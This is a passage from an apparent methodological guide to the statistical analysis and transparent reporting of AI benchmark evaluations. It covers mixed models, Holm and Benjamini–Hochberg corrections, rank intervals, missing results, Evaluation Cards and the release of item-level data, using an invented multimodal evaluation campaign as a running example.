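benchmark accuracy: SE = √(0.05/6,000) = 0.29 points
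generalized accuracy: SE = √((0.16 + 0.05/3)/2,000) = 0.94 points

The 95% interval is ±0.6 points for benchmark accuracy and ±1.8 points for generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark's own items without good evidence that they differ on similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is the right measure if the benchmark contains every item the model will be used on, such as 2,000 forms that a company needs it to read. Most readers of a public evaluation want generalized accuracy.

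Keller and colleagues estimate it with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version gives each AI model m an ability a and each item i a difficulty d, and links them to the chance p of a correct answer:

log(p/(1 − p)) = aₘ − dᵢ

An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance for an item of difficulty 2. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each AI model but treats the item difficulties as random draws from a population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution. Generalized accuracy is a model's average chance of a correct answer over that population.

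Keller and colleagues tested the mixed model on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using the text benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower confidence intervals. Simple averaging also made the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide, because it treated the choice of questions as a source of error even though the questions were fixed.

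The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was particularly difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so evaluators shouldn't rely on such labels to balance a test.

The method can also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic task, but their success varied more from question to question. Adding new questions would therefore make the score more precise mainly for the table problems, while repeating questions would help more for the logic task.

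Narrower intervals are useful only if the assumptions behind them hold. The simple version above assumes that an item is equally hard for every model after accounting for ability. This is doubtful for media, because services apply different size limits to the same photo. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions. The team should also compare the results with simple averages.

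### A version for images, video and sound

A multimodal version would need extra terms. For the video family, the equation might be

log(p/(1 − p)) = aₘ − v − d − u

Here v is the difficulty of the video for all models, d is the additional difficulty of the question, and u is the extra difficulty of this video for this model, beyond what the model's ability would suggest. When two models answer the same questions, v largely cancels but u does not, so leaving out u would make the intervals too narrow, as ignoring clustering does. A similar term for each pair of model and question would account for the three repeats.

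*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of text search, also used a mixed model, because its queries came from datasets of very unequal size and queries from the same dataset tend to resemble each other. In the invented campaign, 200 videos and 20 configurations would give 4,000 values of u, each based on 30 answers, which should be enough to estimate how much u varies.

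The mixed model would also need a separate ability for each family, since an AI model that counts well may understand sound badly. For the judged families, it would need to account for the judge's errors. Otherwise, it would estimate the chance that the judge accepts an answer instead of the chance that the answer is correct. NIST's test covered only text, so before relying on such a model, the team should simulate results with known abilities and check that the 95% intervals contain those abilities about 95% of the time. Until then, simple averages with clustered standard errors should remain the main result.

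### Many comparisons

Even if all 20 configurations were equally good, testing each of their 190 pairs at the 5% level would, on average, flag 9 or 10 pairs as different.

Holm's method limits the chance of finding even one false difference between models to 5%. It sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each difference would be if the two models were equal, from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/190, or about 0.00026, the next with 0.05/189, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Only the differences before that point count as significant.

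The strictest limit requires a difference of 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. If two models differ on 20% of items, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference then takes about 10,100 shared items instead of 3,900. Within one family of 2,000 items, the smallest detectable difference rises from 2.8 points to 4.5. A team that registers fewer comparisons needs fewer items. If a company only wants to know whether any of 19 candidates is better than its current model, the strictest limit is 0.05/19, and about 7,400 items are enough.

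The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Holm's. It keeps the expected share of false differences among those it flags below 5%, so a list of 100 differences might contain about five false ones. This guarantee holds when the tests are independent or related in certain ways, and comparisons that share models do not strictly meet that condition. The method is reasonable for searching the 1,140 comparisons within families for patterns worth a closer look, but Holm's is better for headline claims. The evalci library from Chandrahas offers both.

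Many teams calculate p-values by randomly reshuffling the results, and as Chandrahas notes, the number of reshuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With 1,000 reshuffles, the smallest possible value is about 0.001, which is above Holm's first limit for 190 pairs. No difference could then count as significant, however large. A team would need at least 10,000 reshuffles, and preferably far more.

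In ImpactBench, correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. Terra's lead over Luna on harmful behaviours is 2.1 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points, which implies a p-value of about 0.016. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose this pair, out of 45 possible pairs among ten models, because its overall scores were close. Even if Holm's method had already found 40 clearer differences significant, the next threshold would be 0.05/5 = 0.01, and Terra's lead would not be significant. The researchers describe the intervals as exploratory and uncorrected.

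### Errors that more items cannot reduce

With enough items, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, including one caused by a mistake. At 70% correct, a million independent items would give an interval of ±0.09 points, but if 3% of the answer keys were wrong, the score could still be off by up to 3 points. Wrong keys can also favour one model over another, because they give credit to a model that memorised the published answers and deny it to one that worked out the correct answers.

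Judges can cause the same kind of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) divides the variation in scores into parts, one of which is the tendency of particular judges to favour particular systems. More items do nothing to reduce this part, but more judges do. Suppose each judge's favouritism towards each model has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one judge, a difference between two models would have to exceed

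1.96 × √(2 × 1.5²) = 4.2 points

to count as significant, however many items the judge scored. With four judges whose preferences were independent, the figure would fall to 2.1 points. Real judges share some of their preferences, so the improvement would be smaller.

A difference can also be real but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, recommend testing whether two models differ by more than a chosen amount, called an indifference margin, rather than whether they differ at all. With the invented campaign's margin of 2 points, a lead of 2.5 points with an interval of 1.5 to 3.5 would be real but not clearly large enough to matter. The team should set the margin in advance.

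### Intervals for ranks

A ranking from 1 to 20 looks exact even when several models are practically tied. A rank interval gives the range of places a model could plausibly occupy. Neuhof and Benjamini construct it by comparing the model with every other model, correcting for the number of comparisons with Holm's method, and counting the significant differences in each direction. If three of the 19 other models are significantly better and 11 are significantly worse, the model's rank interval is 4 to 9.

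The width of a rank interval depends heavily on what counts as one unit of evidence. Neuhof and Benjamini used results for 15 models on MMLU, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt, or 570,000 marks per model. When they treated every mark as independent, the rank intervals were very narrow and the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated each subject as one unit, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Treating each prompt as one unit gave narrow intervals again, even with only 57 prompts. The ranking therefore varied more across subjects than across prompt wordings.

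The narrow intervals apply to those particular subjects and questions, while the wider ones allow for a different choice of subjects. The invented campaign has only six families, too few to represent AI abilities in general. Its ranking should therefore use items as the units, or whole videos in the video family, and be presented as describing only these six abilities.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, also predict a model's rank on a new task of the same general kind. They find its rank interval on each existing task, then take a range that covers most of those intervals. With six families, any range narrower than first to last would have a guaranteed coverage of at most about 71%. A 95% guarantee would require at least 40 families.

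Many evaluators find rank intervals by bootstrapping: they draw new sets of items at random from the existing ones and rank the models on each set. This can fail when models are tied. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, bootstrap intervals meant to cover the true ranks 95% of the time did so only 66% of the time. Their own method covered them 98% of the time, so it is somewhat cautious, but it is the safer choice because leading models are often close.

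When these rank intervals are set at 95% for each model separately, an average of one in 20 can still be wrong, so a claim about the whole ranking needs stricter intervals that cover all models at once. Like ordinary confidence intervals, they are also valid for only one look at the data. For leaderboards that people check while results are still coming in, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) offers rank intervals that stay valid however often people look.

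### Incomplete tables

Some models will have no score in some families, because many cannot accept sound and most text-only models cannot produce video. *VHELM* listed which aspects earlier tests had covered for each model it evaluated, and most of the table was empty. Claude 3 Opus had results for knowledge and reasoning but none for the other seven aspects.

If we average only the available scores, a model can rank higher because it has no scores in the hard families. Suppose two configurations both score 75% in the four understanding families, and one also scores 45% in the two generation families. Its average over six families is 65%, so it ranks below the other configuration, which cannot generate anything and averages 75%. Mean win rate has a similar problem, because each model's rate is calculated against a different set of opponents.

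The simplest solution is to compare models only on families they have all attempted. The invented campaign should publish one total for understanding and another for generation, and an overall total only for configurations that can do all six families. It can add a separate score for practical use, in which tasks a model cannot perform count as zero.

Within a family, missing items are easier to handle, because a model of item difficulty can adjust for them. Suppose one configuration correctly answers 80% of 1,000 easy items of difficulty −1, and another correctly answers 60% of 1,000 hard items of difficulty 1. The simple equation used earlier gives abilities of 0.39 and 1.41. On items of difficulty 0, they would score about 60% and 80%, so the second configuration is stronger despite its lower raw score.

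The adjustment works only if other models have answered both sets, since otherwise there is no way to tell which set is harder. An item's failure rate is a poor measure of its difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that estimating difficulty also requires knowing how capable the models that failed or solved the item were. An item that only weak models attempted will look harder than it is.

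Stanford CRFM tested this equation, known as the Rasch model, on 183 language models and over 78,000 questions from 22 datasets. For pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer held out from fitting, the equation predicted a higher chance of success for the correct one 83% of the time on average. That is accurate enough to help fill in missing results among similar questions, but the test covered only text.

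Difficulty estimates can also show that a set of items has become too easy to rank the best models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) analysed 11 text benchmarks with a related method and found that item difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. In the simple equation, a model with an ability of 3 would answer an item of difficulty 1 correctly 88% of the time. Such models get nearly the same results on easy items, so comparing them requires harder ones.

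No statistical model can safely fill in a configuration's results for a whole missing family. Its scores for counting and text reading are weak evidence about the videos it would produce, and the campaign has no data on its videos to check a prediction against. The table should have a blank cell and a note explaining why.

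## What the published report should contain

The invented campaign now has corrected scores and intervals for 20 configurations, but few readers will want all of them. A buyer may read only two sentences, while another evaluator may want every model answer. The report should therefore open with a short headline, followed by the supporting evidence in increasing detail.

### Layers for different readers

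| Layer | Contents | Who can use it to check what |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | One to three sentences with the date, the abilities tested and the interval | A buyer or journalist can see whether a lead exceeds the margin of error |
| Results by probe family | One row per configuration in each family | Someone with a particular use in mind can see how a model does at that task and how often it fails to answer |
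| Protocol | The registered plan, prompts, media rules, settings and departures from the plan | A developer can check that the team ran its model properly, and another evaluator can repeat the work |
| Evidence on raters | Instructions to raters, agreement between people, and the judge's errors for each configuration | A researcher can see whether the judge favoured some models |
| Item-level records | The answer, marks and settings for each instance | A statistician can recompute the totals, try other weights and look for faulty items |

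Each figure should link to the layer that supports it. The EvalEval Coalition, a community that studies AI evaluation, does this on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A score on a model's page can have a badge that links to the full record, including the settings and software version.

### A results row and a headline

Here are Model P's rows for two of the six families, shown as columns. Model Q is the baseline the team named in its registered plan.

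| | Counting | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model P, version 2026-09-15, medium reasoning | The same |
| Items and repeats | 2,000 × 3 | 2,000 × 3 |
| Failures, out of 6,000 | 9 refusals, 14 format errors, 4 outages | 41 refusals, 11 outages |
| Automatic rater | Exact matching | Judge, corrected with 93 human ratings |
| Raw score | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| Corrected score | 71.3% (no correction needed) | 66.8% |
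| 95% interval | 69.5% to 73.1% | 59.3% to 74.3% |
| Difference from Model Q (95% interval) | +2.4 points (0.8 to 4.0) | +3.1 points (−4.0 to 10.2) |

The smaller lead, in counting, is better established because all the counting answers were scored by exact matching, while the image scores depend on 93 human ratings. The report should give the difference between the two models its own line because readers can't work it out from the models' separate intervals. The paired comparison shows a lead in counting, even though Model Q's score of 68.9% has an interval of 67.1% to 70.7%, which overlaps with Model P's and so suggests a tie.

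A poor headline for these results would be "Model P is the best multimodal AI, scoring 72.4%." It turns six abilities into all of multimodal AI, uses the raw judge scores and gives no margin of error. The data could support this instead:

"In October 2026, Model P averaged 70.1% across six tested abilities (95% interval 67.6% to 72.6%). Its 1.3-point lead over Model Q (−1.1 to 3.7) is too small to show which model is better overall. Model P scored 2.4 points higher than Model Q (0.8 to 4.0) at counting objects in photographs."

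The team can single out counting because it registered one comparison with Model Q in each family, and the counting result remains significant after Holm's correction for all six comparisons. The team should not call the lead large, because the true difference could be smaller than the campaign's 2-point target.

### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards, a reporting format and public website from June 2026, shows how far current reports are from this standard. It is separate from *EvalCards*, an earlier proposal by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025).

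To decide what a report should contain, Reuel, Chim and colleagues screened 748 papers for *EVALUATION CARDS* (2026), kept 52 and extracted 730 recommendations from them. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff (ten people according to the abstract, 12 according to the participant list). The resulting framework has five stages: design, preparation, execution, later access and maintenance, and publication. The website covers only what evaluators normally publish, so it leaves out details such as pilot runs.

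Evaluation Cards joins three kinds of data:

- Benchmark data describe a test's purpose, contents and limitations. A language model extracts them from papers and dataset pages, and software checks them against those sources.
- Run data give the scores, the settings and the organisation that reported them. They come from Every Eval Ever, a shared database that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe.
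- Model data, such as release dates and sizes, come from public catalogues.

Data from different sources is hard to combine because the sources use different names for the same model or benchmark, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the matching software was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks.

For each score, the website shows whether basic settings are missing, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the result, and whether other reports give a different score. Readers can choose a plain summary or a research view. Where the summary reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", the research view lists the missing settings.

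Reuel and colleagues applied this to 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks:

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Results lacking at least one basic setting, such as temperature or maximum output length | 96.5% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Results from several organisations that differed by more than 5 points | 51.9% (94 of 181) |
| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |

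The last figure is weaker evidence of poor documentation than it looks, because it mainly reflects missing benchmark cards, the documents that fill most of these fields. The project had so far made cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card were 93% complete and those without one were 11% complete. Developers may have documented the benchmarks without cards well elsewhere. Some missing settings may also be in the original paper, since a leaderboard can omit details such as temperature.

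The disagreements between organisations are more worrying. On MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, one source reports 76.4% for the model QwQ-32B and another reports 12.0%. Guessing among the benchmark's ten options would score about 10%, so the lower figure probably comes from a faulty run or a different scale, but a reader who saw only that figure could not tell.

By November, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* page covered 134,652 results, and 78% of them lacked at least one setting. This does not show that reporting has improved since June, because the project has changed its list of settings and added many results.

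Evaluation Cards covers only evaluations of language models, and Every Eval Ever only partly supports multimodal ones. The invented campaign can use the framework but has to add its own fields for frame sampling, image resolution and soundtracks. Reuel and colleagues also warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, although a team can fully document a badly designed test.

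### What AITE will display

NIST has promised a public leaderboard for AITE, its programme of tests on secret data. Its list of fields is shorter than the invented campaign's row:

| Information | AITE's promised display | Every Eval Ever's format |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, dataset and score | Yes | Required |
| Measure of uncertainty | Yes | Optional |
| Who ran the evaluation | NIST runs all of them | Required |
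| Model settings | Not listed | Optional |
| Failed answers | Not listed | Optional, in item-level files |
| Item-level records | Not listed | Optional |

NIST promises to report uncertainty for every score, which is an advantage over most leaderboards. It also runs every model itself, so differences in settings between evaluators matter less. NIST could still add settings and failure counts to the display, because they would reveal nothing about the secret items.

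### The case for publishing item-level records

When evaluators release individual results, laboratories such as Stanford's AIMS can build collections like the *Measurement Data Bank*, which holds 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million items from 270 benchmarks. AIMS arranges such data in a response matrix, a table with a row for each AI system, a column for each item and scores in the cells. A blank cell means nobody tested that system on that item.

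The collection includes VHELM, with 93,127 items and the original images and outputs. The collection also includes FETV, a test of four video generators on 619 prompts, with individual human ratings and five automatic measures. A researcher with a new automatic rater could compare its ratings with the human ones without recruiting more people, although the generators date from 2023.

A useful release needs each model's name and version as well as its individual answers. Two gaps in the collection illustrate this. The release for SugarCrepe, a test of matching images with captions, has individual answers for GPT-4V but only totals for 17 other models, so readers can't make paired comparisons. AIMS's *InterMT* page has human ratings of two models on 12,557 items but identifies the models only by codes, so readers can't connect the ratings to any product.

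Individual records can also reveal faults that a total hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three language models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with the published records, item by item. On one reasoning benchmark, the published answers from Pythia-6.9B were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced actual answers with low but non-zero scores.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found a different kind of fault in a set of 1,000 deduction puzzles. A typical puzzle states that Emily is a wolf and that wolves fear mice, then asks what Emily fears. When the researchers grouped puzzles that the same models tended to solve, the answer was almost always sheep in one group, wolf in another, and mouse or cat in the third. Success therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, not just on its ability to reason.

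### Reasons to withhold some records

The main objection to full release is that test items may contaminate training data. The position paper on item-level data replies that publication also helps developers recognise those items and filter them out. This helps developers who want a fair test, but it offers little protection against those who would leave the items in to raise their scores.

A photograph can show a stranger's face or reveal where it was taken, and a voice can identify a speaker even without a name. A licence to test models on a film clip may not allow the team to redistribute the clip, and providers' terms may restrict how the team can use model outputs. The team should check the licences and terms before the run, while it can still ask for permission or choose other material.

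These objections apply mostly to the questions and media, so the team can still publish the marks:

| Material | Release |
|---|---|
| Marks, settings, and item and video identifiers for all 720,000 instances | Immediately |
| Questions, answer keys and model outputs for a random 80% of items | Immediately, where licences and privacy allow |
| The same material for the other 20% | After new items have replaced them |
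| Licensed or personal media | To approved researchers under an agreement, or as a link and a digital fingerprint |
| Raters' names and contact details | Never (use random codes) |

Outsiders could recompute every average, clustered standard error and paired comparison from the first row alone, without seeing the questions, provided the marks include the human ratings and their selection probabilities. The team could also publish a fingerprint of the withheld items at the same time, so that it could later prove it had not changed them.

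The team can also use the withheld 20% to check future models for contamination, by comparing their scores on a family's 1,600 published items with those on its 400 withheld items. For a model with 70% accuracy, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points in one family, or 3.6 points across all four understanding families, so it would miss mild contamination.

The position paper recommends withholding items, requiring approval for access and delaying release, but acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work in practice. Access agreements are the weakest of them, because the team is unlikely to find out if someone passes on a file.

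### Dates, versions and corrections

The report should give the run dates and publication date for each score. The report, the items, the scoring code and the results should each have a version number. The team should generate every number in the report from one frozen version of the results, because numbers can easily become inconsistent. The Evaluation Cards paper, for example, gives 101,843 results in its abstract and 101,955 in its main text.

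Batzner and colleagues propose never overwriting a published record. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays in place with a link to its replacement. A record that should never have been published also stays, with a retraction notice and a reason. Anyone who relied on the old figure can then see what happened to it. The procedure was untested when they described it, because nobody had yet disputed a record.

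If a reader finds 12 wrong answer keys in the counting family after publication, the errors could change a score by up to 0.6 points. The team should apply its registered rule for faulty items, rescore all 20 configurations and publish version 1.1 with the old and new scores side by side. Rescoring only one model because its developer complained would give that model an unfair advantage.

Some complaints have no clear answer. For example, a developer may object that the team used an outdated version of the testing software, even though that version was current at the time. Batzner and colleagues would keep the original result, mark it as disputed and invite a new run. Readers also need a simple way to report errors. Every record on the Evaluation Cards website has a link for corrections, according to the EvalEval Coalition's page *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*.

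### Funding, access and missing runs

The report should name everyone who funded the evaluation and any developers who gave free access to their models. Reuel and colleagues disclose that one of them receives support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others. Their database includes models from OpenAI and Google. Readers are entitled to know about this overlap, even though it isn't evidence of bias.

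The report should state whether the team accessed the models through the public service or used a special version, and whether the tested version is the one on sale. It should also disclose whether any developer saw the results early or could delay, edit or block them.

Leaving runs out of the report can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model on one family of 2,000 items and publishes only the best result. If any two versions differ on 20% of items, the published score will on average be about 1.1 points too high, which is more than half the difference the campaign aims to detect. The report should therefore list every configuration and full run the team started, including those it abandoned, and explain why any were left out of the results.

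### A checklist for publication

| Before publishing, confirm that | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|
| The headline names the abilities, dates and interval | The analysis code and the frozen results file |
| Every configuration has a complete results row | A count of 36,000 records per configuration, with failures by type |
| The team followed its plan or explained each change | The time-stamped registration and a list of departures |
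| The judge's errors do not explain the ranking | Human and judge marks on the same answers, for each configuration |
| The results repeat | Scores on the control items from the first and last days |
| Outsiders can recompute the totals | The item-level marks and a script that reproduces the main table |
| Withheld material has a stated reason | A fingerprint of the withheld items and the conditions for their release |
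| Readers can trace corrections | Version numbers, a change log and a contact address |
| Funding and access are clear | A list of funders and the terms of each developer's involvement |
| No run has disappeared | A log of every run started, with reasons for exclusions |
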